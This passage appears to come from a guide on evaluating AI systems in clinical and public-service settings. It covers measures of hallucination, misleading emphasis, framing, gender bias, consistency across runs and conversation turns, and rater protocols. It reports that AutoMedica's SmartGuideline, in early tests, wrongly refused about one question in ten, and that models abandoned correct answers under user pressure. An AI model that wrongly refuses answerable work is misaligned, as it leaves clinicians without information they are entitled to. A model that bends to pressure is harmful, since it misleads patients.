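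The first results below come from MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* and count only major hallucinations, meaning those that could plausibly mislead a clinical decision. The later results come from the pilot's final report.

| Stage and system | Tests | Hallucinations | "Omissions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 | 35 (10.5%) |
| GPT-4o, same stage | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
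| Later SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, same stage | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The final report gives the early "omission" rate as 35 out of 413, or 8.5%. Since 413 is 333 plus 80, somebody may have added GPT-4o's tests to SmartGuideline's total by mistake.

The MHRA used "omission" to mean that a system gave no response or wrongly said that it didn't have enough information. This is a wrongful refusal, a kind of abstention. If SmartGuideline had given the right dose of a drug but left out a warning about pregnancy, the answer would not have counted as an omission. The low figure of 1.1% therefore doesn't measure how often facts were missing from the answers it did give.

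The definition also affects the risk score. The final report gives these refusals the lowest severity score, 1, and says they carry no clinical risk because the doctor receives no information to act on. This slightly understates the risk, since a doctor in a hurry might rely on memory instead, but the doctor can at least see the refusal. Participants in the MHRA's workshop argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially when clinicians don't know it is missing. The missing allergy is an omission of that kind, so a hospital shouldn't copy the severity score of 1 into its assessment of note-writing software.

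In the early results, AutoMedica's strict safeguards prevented major hallucinations but also made the tool refuse questions with slightly unfamiliar wording. The workshop compared this trade-off to a diagnostic test, where reducing false alarms can mean missing more cases of the disease. At the early rates, SmartGuideline was the safer system if a major hallucination did more than 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (10.5 divided by 7.5). That seems very likely, although doctors may stop using a tool that wrongly refuses one question in ten.

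The trade-off had almost disappeared by the later test. The early version could search only one set of guidelines and handled rewording poorly, and adding data on medicines improved its performance. The later version's rate of wrongful refusals was not significantly different from GPT-4o's. It still had no recorded hallucinations, though a system with a low hallucination rate could also produce none in 436 tests.

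GPT-4o's later hallucination rate also depends on the definition. Of its 23 hallucinations, 12 involved correct information that the sources didn't support and 8 involved incorrect guideline sources, with some overlap. Only 7 involved factual errors, which is 1.6% of its answers. SmartGuideline's advantage over GPT-4o is much larger on groundedness than on factual accuracy.

Some of the remaining refusals depended on the wording of the question. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A test for wrongful refusals should therefore word each question in several ways.

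## How is misleading emphasis measured?

The constructed consultation note reports the coughed-up blood and the chest X-ray correctly. Both facts pass a groundedness check and count towards coverage, even though they come last in the note. To detect this misleading emphasis, testers have to measure how an output presents its facts as well as which facts it contains.

Emphasis is too vague to score as a whole, but testers can observe five parts of it. The table applies them to the constructed note. As in the coverage example, critical facts have a weight of 5 and other facts have a weight of 3 or 1.

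| Part | Measure | Constructed note |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Reported critical facts that appear in the first half | 0 of 2 |
| | Pairs of facts in which the more important one comes first | 3 of 16 |
| Space | Critical facts' share of the words, against their share of the weight | 25% against 48% |
| Tone | Share of outputs whose tone differs from the source's | Needs many notes |
| Strength of claim | Supported claims that are firmer or weaker than in the source | 0 of 7 |
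| Treatment of comparable people | Difference between outputs when only the person changes | Needs a second version of the conversation |

Most published studies of emphasis tested models from 2025 or earlier. Their methods are still useful, but the error rates they report are weak evidence about current systems.

### Order and space

The first-half figure is easy to explain but crude, and comparing pairs of facts uses more of the information. The note includes seven of the ten listed facts. Among those seven, there are 16 pairs in which one fact has more weight than the other, and the heavier fact comes first in only three of them. A random order would put the heavier fact first in eight pairs on average.

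Testers can measure space by counting words. Seven of the note's 28 words cover the two critical facts, which carry 10 of the 21 points assigned to the facts it reports. The travel vaccines get four words, as many as the blood. Word counts matter more in a two-page summary, where a minor complaint can fill a paragraph while a mention of suicidal thoughts gets half a sentence.

Both measures depend on how people read. Many medical notes end with a plan, and a doctor who knows the layout will look there for the X-ray. Testers could therefore accept the X-ray under a "Plan" heading but still require the blood to appear in the first three sentences, as in the harm scenario for buried warning signs.

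When they have no weighted list of facts, researchers have looked at which part of the source a summary draws on. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) split each source into three equal parts and compared each part's embedding with the summary's. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. On average, 5.94% of summaries met that test.

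This score is a poor measure of misleading emphasis. The opening of a source may deserve the extra attention, and a summary that relied too heavily on the ending would pass. The score also ignores where the summary puts each fact, so a note could draw evenly on the whole conversation and still mention the blood last.

Limiting the length of a summary is a better way to find out what a model prioritizes. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* asked 13 models for summaries of 10 to 200 words. As summaries get shorter, the least important content should disappear first. A hospital could test its note-writing software the same way. If a 20-word note includes the travel vaccines but not the blood, the software prioritizes the wrong content.

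The researchers also asked 18 experts to rate the importance of questions that a summary might answer. They compared these ratings with the models' behaviour using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was only 0.24. They measured agreement between models with a different statistic, so we can't tell exactly how much closer the models are to each other than to the experts.

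For example, all three physicians rated the statistical results of clinical trials 5 out of 5 for importance. The model rated them 4, but the emphasis in its summaries corresponded to a rating of only 2.5. Across models, the correlation between stated priorities and those reflected in the summaries was 0.33, so asking a model what it considers important cannot replace testing its summaries.

### Tone and framing

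Alessa and colleagues also measured how often a summary changes the tone of its source. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of pairs with different labels:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of pairs, and I is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and the tone changed in 21.86% of cases on average.

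That figure probably includes many labelling errors. Suppose the labeller is right 90% of the time and its mistakes on the source and the summary are independent. It would then report a change in more than 18% of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but testers should measure it. They can run the labeller on pairs that people have judged to match in tone and count how often it reports a difference.

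The score also combines changes in opposite directions. In the news interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries went from neutral to negative, and 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral. A hospital worried that summaries will play down warning signs should count the changes from negative to neutral separately, because they are more likely to delay treatment.

Tone is only one part of framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* counts a summary as framed if its choice of details, its wording or the way it assigns blame favours one interpretation of the events. Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles was framed. The summaries came from 27 systems, all from 2024 or earlier. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure.

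The experts' labels provided a correction for the models' mistakes. The experts agreed that a summary was framed in 77.8% of the cases where the models had voted "framed", but they also found framing in 16.3% of the cases where the models had voted "not framed". The estimated framing rate for a system is therefore

0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the models voted "framed" for 60% of a system's summaries, its estimated rate after correction would be 53%. The correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on every system's summaries and on human ones. This may be untrue, since some of the summaries came from other GPT models.

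Human writers framed about 31% of summaries on health and science and 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate on health and science, and nearly all did on politics. Models with extra training on this kind of summary had rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Weaker models often had low rates too, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

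A framed summary isn't necessarily misleading, because the label describes only the summary and not whether the source supports it. For example, a summary may be right to call something a scandal if the article is about one. The rate of framing in human-written summaries is a more sensible comparison than zero. A team that wants to measure misemphasis should also ask raters whether the source supports the summary's interpretation.

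### Strength of claim

Testers can measure changes in certainty by matching each claim with its source and rating both on a short scale, such as possible, probable and certain. Changing "probably viral" to "viral" moves the claim up one step. Testers should count upward and downward moves separately, because the two would cancel out in an average even though overstating a diagnosis and understating a warning sign can both cause harm.

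Scientific summaries have a related problem, in which a finding about one group of people becomes a general truth. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original papers. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
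- the present tense, where the past tense would limit a result to the people studied
- a recommendation to act

One trial found that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a prescriber might need.

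Peters and Chin-Yee used three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
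| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across the models that received it, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though it seemed to lower them for Claude. A hospital that adds "be accurate" to its prompt should therefore test the result. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

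The study's main score is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of originals with one. This can hide errors, because narrowed conclusions offset broadened ones. On 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, so its net score was about zero. A risk assessment needs the number of broadened conclusions, because excessive caution in one summary doesn't help a reader misled by another.

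The three signs also differ in seriousness, so testers should report them separately. With the simple prompt, 51 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries made a claim more general, 41 switched to the present tense and only 5 turned a finding into a recommendation. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" will rarely alter a treatment, while a new recommendation easily could.

Models did worse than experts at summarising the same 100 full-length medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for doctors. Summaries by press officers would probably have been an easier standard to meet.

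Newer models may have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific statements more highly than laypeople and experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science while people disfavoured them. These findings are about preferences, so the summary test would have to be repeated to get current error rates.

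### Comparable people

Two patients with the same needs should get summaries with the same emphasis. To test this, an evaluator copies a record and changes only one attribute, such as gender, age or ethnicity. The system then summarises both versions, and the evaluator compares the summaries using the measures above.

Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) used this method on the social care records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman swapped the gender in each record and compared the models' summaries of the two versions for tone, word use and themes. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any of the measures. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health problems, while its summaries of women's records more often played down the women's needs.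 If a council used such summaries to decide who gets care, women could receive less care than men with identical records.

A model may summarise the same record differently on each run, so summaries of two versions may differ by chance. The evaluator should have the model summarise each version several times and compare the gap between versions with the gap between repeat runs. Suppose 90% of the men's summaries mention falls in the first three sentences, compared with 82% of the women's. If repeat runs on the same version differ by only about one percentage point, the eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

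The swap has to leave a plausible record. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a history that includes a hysterectomy changes the gender but also makes the record medically implausible. The test also can't show which version is right, and a system that played down everyone's needs equally would pass.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The largest study of emphasis in everyday use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible. In all, 271 journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant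 had written them.

The journalists rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it would materially affect that aspect of the answer.

| Criterion | Answers with significant issues | Range between broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
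| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% to 67% |

Editorialising means adding words that imply a judgement absent from the cited source. For example, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for a claim that Donald Trump had calculated tariffs by "simplistic, even flawed" methods, but RTBF had used neither word. The journalists found 141 significant cases in the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%.

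The context criterion measures whether an answer gives a non-expert enough information and enough points of view to understand the subject. Much of what it measures is omission. Copilot, which wrote the shortest answers, had significant issues in 23% of them, compared with 10% to 13% for the others.

Some context failures amount to misleading emphasis, because a missing detail changes how significant a true statement seems. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events, but researchers had investigated only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would think climate change had intensified 11% of the events studied, when the share was 86%.

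The headline figure of 45% mostly reflects sourcing problems, so a risk assessment shouldn't use it as a rate of misleading emphasis. The rates for context and editorialising are more relevant, but they may be too low. Project teams checked the significant issues that journalists had flagged, which would remove false alarms but not find problems the journalists had missed.

The differences between broadcasters are also hard to interpret. Each broadcaster evaluated about 120 answers, so if the differences were due only to chance, its context figure would usually be within six or seven points of the average. The actual figures varied more than that. The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, or the journalists may have applied different standards. The published method includes training and examples for the journalists but no figure for how well they agreed.

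ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT in Belgium that it mainly targeted the European Union. This resembles a swapped-attribute test, but the answers came from different assistants with different instructions, so the contrast only suggests that emphasis depends on who is asking. A proper test would put both versions of the question to the same assistant.

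In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues of any type had fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there had probably been no new round by July 2026, because Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event that month, still quoted the October 2025 figures. All four companies have since released newer models.

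### Is emphasis a matter of taste?

Two editors can disagree about which fact belongs in the first sentence without either being wrong. If raters' answers mostly reflected personal preference, a misemphasis rate would be a poor measure of how often outputs mislead.

Published agreement figures vary widely with the question. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, an independent coder who didn't know where the texts came from checked 100 of them. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The coding included whether a sentence is in the present tense, which takes little judgement to decide. For framing, which takes more, *Frame In, Frame Out* reports a kappa of 0.616, but this compares the GPT models' votes with the experts' labels, so it doesn't show how well people agree with each other.

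Judgements of importance varied most in the salience study. The average correlation between experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.16 for discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Two astrophysicists rated the importance of explaining a study's broader context as 1 out of 5, while another rated it as 4. The physicians all gave 5 to the treatment a trial had tested, partly because it determines whether the study affects their decisions.

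The physicians probably agreed more because they had a similar use for the summary in mind. A stated task gives raters that common purpose. For example, "Could a colleague with 30 seconds to decide on an urgent referral miss the blood?" has a more definite answer than "Is the blood prominent enough?" The harm scenario specifies the colleague, the decision and the consequence. None of these studies compared agreement with and without a stated task, so a team should check the effect on its own raters before relying on it.

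Some disagreement will remain, and it may be legitimate because readers differ. A family doctor and a radiologist, for example, need different things from the same note. The team can score the note separately for each reader instead of averaging their preferences into an order that suits neither.

### Comparing readers' decisions

The most direct test measures how emphasis affects readers' decisions instead of collecting opinions about it. One group reads the source, another reads the summary, and the testers compare their decisions. Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of framing affects readers, based on Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 finding that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A reader test would show whether it affects the particular readers and decision being studied.

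For the consultation note, the test could work like this:

1. A panel of specialists reads the full transcripts of several consultations and agrees on the right decision for each, such as an urgent referral.
2. Testers randomly assign each participating doctor to read either the transcript or the AI note for each case. No doctor sees both versions of the same case.
3. The doctors reading the notes get as much time as they would have at work.
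4. Each doctor chooses between an urgent referral, a routine appointment and no action. Nobody mentions emphasis.
5. The testers compare the share of right decisions in the two groups.

Suppose 200 doctors read the transcript of the constructed consultation and another 200 read the note. If 180 of the first group (90%) and 160 of the second (80%) make an urgent referral, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. With 50 doctors in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about −4 to 24, which would leave open whether the note had any effect.

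This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because the note also leaves out the smoking and falsely reports a clear chest. The testers need a third group to read the same eight claims with the blood mentioned first. If 88% of that group refer the patient, the order of the claims accounts for eight of the 10 percentage points and the other errors account for the remaining two.

The result also depends on how long the doctors have to read the transcript. If they have an hour, the test measures how much worse their decisions are with the note than under ideal conditions. If they have two minutes, many will miss the blood in the transcript too, and the note may lead to better decisions despite its poor order. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the software should also compare the software's notes with the ones its doctors write now.

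Doctors who know they are in an experiment probably read more carefully than usual, so the test may underestimate the harm. A language model would be a poor substitute for the doctors because it processes the whole note and doesn't skim from fatigue.

Reader tests are too expensive to run on every version of the software, but a hospital can use one to check its cheaper measures, such as a rule that the blood must be mentioned in the first three sentences. That rule is stricter than necessary if doctors make the same decisions whether the blood is mentioned in the third sentence or the fifth. It is too lenient if they miss the blood in the second sentence because the first is about travel vaccines.

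## How is consistency across interactions measured?

Two claimants on the same benefit ask a benefits office's chatbot how soon they must report a new job. It tells one "within 14 days" and the other "within a month". If the real deadline is 14 days, the second claimant could lose money by following official advice. A tester who asked the question only once might well have seen the right answer and missed the wrong one.

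Consistency means that equivalent requests get equivalent answers. Requests can be equivalent in several ways, and each needs a separate test because each relates to a different harm scenario.

| What the tester varies | Harm scenario | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt, repeated) | Two claimants get different deadlines, and one misses the real one | Share of questions answered correctly on every try |
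| The wording | A patient writes "tight chest" instead of "chest pain", and the chatbot recommends waiting | Share of questions answered correctly in every wording |
| The turn in the conversation | A chatbot warns a patient with kidney disease against ibuprofen, then recommends it four messages later | Share of conversations with an unjustified contradiction |
| The user | A claimant who writes in halting English gets a shorter list of entitlements than a fluent claimant with the same needs | Difference in error rates between matched groups |
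| The version of the system | Staff rely on an answer they once checked, but an update has changed it | Share of previously right answers that are now wrong |

IMDA uses "robustness" for dependable behaviour when inputs vary, for example through rewording or spelling mistakes, and reserves "consistency" for stable results across repeated runs.

### The same prompt, repeated

Suppose two systems each answer 95% of questions correctly, and a tester asks every question eight times. System A makes its errors at random, so its chance of getting a question right on all eight tries is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. System B gets the same 5% of questions wrong every time and the rest right, so it answers 95% of the questions correctly on all eight tries.

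| | System A (random errors) | System B (repeated errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Questions right on all eight tries | 66% | 95% |
| Pairs of runs that agree | about 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy if three runs vote | over 99% | 95% |

Average accuracy can't distinguish the two systems because it counts right answers without recording how they are spread over the questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that fail predictably on certain tasks and agents that fail at random.

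The two systems also need different remedies. The developer of System A can run each question three times and return the majority answer, or have the system decline to answer when the answers differ. Neither would help System B, which gives the same wrong answer every time. Its developer has to find the 5% of questions it gets wrong and correct the cause, perhaps an old leaflet, or stop the system from answering questions on those topics.

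The all-tries figure doesn't measure the share of people who get a wrong answer, which is 5% for both systems if people ask all the questions equally often. With System A, one claimant in 20 gets a wrong answer to any given question, so two claimants who compare answers may discover the problem. System B gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks one of the questions it gets wrong, so they can't discover the problem by comparing answers.

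Testers can estimate the all-tries figure for k tries from more than k runs. If a question gets c right answers in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With five right answers in six runs, the estimate for four tries is 5/15, or 33%.

Pairwise agreement doesn't need a reference answer. Two answers agree if they mean the same thing, however they are worded. If six out of eight runs give "14 days" and two give "a month", 16 of the 28 pairs agree, which is 57%. Two consultation notes will rarely agree on everything, so it's better to compare them one critical fact at a time, such as whether each note includes the penicillin allergy.

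Scoring each case by its worst run suits errors that could kill someone. The tester produces several notes from one transcript and fails the case if any of them omits the allergy. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and report it, because a case is more likely to fail with more runs. If each note independently had a 1% chance of omitting the allergy, 8% of cases would fail with eight runs and 63% with 100.

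Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency directly. A system that succeeds on a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)² for that task, which is 0 when it succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. System A would score 0.81 and System B 1. A system that was wrong every time would also score 1, so the score is only useful alongside an accuracy figure. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over two years.

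Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests a busy server is processing, and a tiny difference in the total can change one word and then everything after it. Testers should therefore repeat runs even at fixed settings.

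*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes have more serious consequences, and keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people or reorder the clauses, and its answer can differ from the original's, so the families test slightly more than rewording.

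Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four tries.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
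| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models average 86% on the strict score. They would have averaged only about 60% if their errors had been independent, so they resemble System B more than System A. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A tester who used only one question from each family would have missed many of these weaknesses.

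Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. Visual perception errors, which matter little for a text-only chatbot, made up 73% of the wrong answers. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody measured how they would do over 16 attempts.

The effort setting affected consistency more than it affected single answers. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its single-try score fell by about 5 points and its strict score by 17. An organisation that lowers the effort setting to save money should repeat its consistency tests as well as its accuracy tests.

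### Disagreement as a sign of hallucination

Early research used inconsistency to detect hallucinations without a reference answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) has the model answer the same prompt several times and flags sentences that the other answers don't support. Facts the model learned in training should recur across answers, while invented details should vary. The method was tested on 238 texts generated by GPT-3, mostly short biographies.

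Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures the disagreement more precisely:

1. The model answers one question about ten times.
2. An entailment check puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. The tester works out the share of answers, p, in each group and calculates −Σ p ln p.

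For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The entropy would be 0.61 if seven of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, and 0 if all ten were the same.

The method scored an average of 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of tasks and older models. Guessing scores 0.5, and an entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

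*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious that gap is. It classed an error as self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 extra samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones.

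Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so a user is still better off with it, but agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are right.

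Among later methods, *SelfCheck-Eval* still compares a response with other samples from the model, and one of its modules looks for words that are unusual among them. It can therefore also miss errors that the model repeats. Tan and colleagues added a second model, which is more promising because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

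A hospital could reasonably have a live chatbot pass a question to a pharmacist when its answers vary. But the hospital shouldn't use agreement between answers to estimate the error rate, because System B would then appear to make no errors.

### Later turns of a conversation

People rarely put everything into their first message. A patient might ask "Can I take ibuprofen?" and then mention, one at a time, a sore knee, a blood pressure tablet and a kidney problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. As a control, they gave the model all the pieces as a list in one message, which shows whether any drop in performance came from rewording the request or from spreading it over several turns.

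Laban and colleagues found that 15 models scored about 90% on average when given the whole request at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. With the request in pieces, the models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a great deal. The models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers.

These models are out of date, but newer tests have found smaller versions of the same problem. Handa and Azad (2026, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*) applied the method to systems that search documents before answering, using ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answer quality fell by 11.7% and variation between runs rose by 47%. When the system searched using only the user's latest message, quality fell by 16.3%, because a message like "my kidneys aren't great" is a poor search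 query for a question about ibuprofen. The search method that did best on complete questions had the largest drop, so a hospital can't choose a search method from single-question tests alone.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ran mid-2026 models three times on long dialogues and checked their replies against lists of requirements weighted by importance. GPT-5.5, the best performer, met 77% of the requirements in an average run, but 67% in all three runs.

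The cause is still in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to poor communication between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and reduced it by rewriting users' messages as explicit instructions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Both results suggest that developers can fix the drop, but until they do, patients can still get wrong answers, whatever the cause.

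A tester can measure contradictions by comparing each answer with the earlier ones and reporting the share of conversations with at least one contradiction that no new information justifies. Longer conversations have more pairs of answers that could conflict (45 pairs in ten turns), so the length should be fixed. A low rate doesn't mean the answers are correct. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes details that a model invented early in a conversation and carried through to a wrong final answer. Such a conversation may contain no contradictions, so the final answer needs checking too.

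Models sometimes contradict an earlier answer because the user suggests a different one. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 17 models medical questions and then suggesting wrong answers one at a time. It measured the share of questions on which a model kept its right answer at every turn. On difficult cases from medical journals where one of the options was right, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 2.3 points lower than when it saw all the options together. When the right response was "none of the above", its accuracy fell by 29.5 points. A hospital that tested only questions with a right answer among the options would have missed this weakness.

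### Different users, and when answers should differ

Swapped-attribute tests change only a characteristic such as gender and check whether the system treats people with the same needs alike. Testers also need to vary how the test users write, and IMDA suggests including both novice and tech-savvy users. Testers measure the difference in error rates between matched groups, because an overall rate could hide much worse service for a small group.

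Scripted questions may not represent real users well. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested chatbots with fixed prompts, with red teamers and with ordinary users, and scored the risk of invalid or unreliable output from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users, while a TV chatbot scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 with ordinary users. The pilot used only a few fixed prompts, and the users' scores included their own opinions, so the exact differences mean little. But they suggest that fixed prompts can either overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use.

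The correct answer often depends on the user. A pregnant patient should get different advice about ibuprofen from one who isn't, and a claimant in Scotland may fall under different rules from one in England. A chatbot can also use simpler words for a user who struggles with reading, as long as the dose and the warnings stay the same.

Testers can separate adaptation from harmful inconsistency by listing, for each question, the facts that should change the answer. They then need pairs of prompts that differ only in irrelevant details, such as spelling or the user's name, to check that the substance of the answer stays the same. They also need pairs that differ in a relevant fact, such as pregnancy, to check that the answer changes as it should. Without this second check, a chatbot that told everyone to take ibuprofen would get a perfect score.

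The same rule applies within a conversation. A chatbot should change its advice when a patient mentions a kidney problem, but not when the patient asks "Are you sure?" Guo and colleagues tested both cases by sometimes suggesting the right answer after a model had correctly rejected a wrong one. Many models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so most of their changes in answer were not adaptation.

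### Successive versions

An update can raise a chatbot's average accuracy and still break answers that people rely on. If the old version gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 970, the update may have corrected 20 answers and broken none, or corrected 45 and broken 25. Testers should list the broken answers and check them against the harm scenarios, since one of them could be the advice on penicillin.

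Some of these changes will be due to chance. If the old version made its errors at random, like System A, running it again would turn about 48 right answers into wrong ones. The tester therefore needs to run each version several times and should look for questions whose success rate has clearly fallen.

The organisation also has to know when the version changes so it can retest. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital whose software still requested the old model by name would have received answers from a model the hospital had never tested.

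## How far can human and automated judges be trusted?

Suppose two clinicians check the same 200 AI-written consultation notes. One finds errors in four notes and the other in ten, so the measured error rate is 2% or 5%, depending on whose count the hospital uses. A language model acting as judge might well give a third figure. The hospital needs to know how reliable its judges are before it can draw conclusions about the software.

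### A protocol for human raters

Raters need written definitions that settle small questions in advance. Seethakantha and colleagues, who had clinicians mark errors in discharge instructions, reproduce such guidelines. Under these guidelines, two invented drugs in one sentence count as two errors. "Please take your medications as prescribed" doesn't count as an error, even if the source never mentions it, because it is general advice. Raters mark the shortest stretch of text that needs replacing to make the statement correct.

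Two people who know the subject should rate every output independently. Annotators for *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of hallucination detectors, struggled with articles full of European sports terms, which the team had to drop. Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an output or how any other person or automated judge has rated it. A third rater should settle disagreements, ideally without knowing who gave which verdict.

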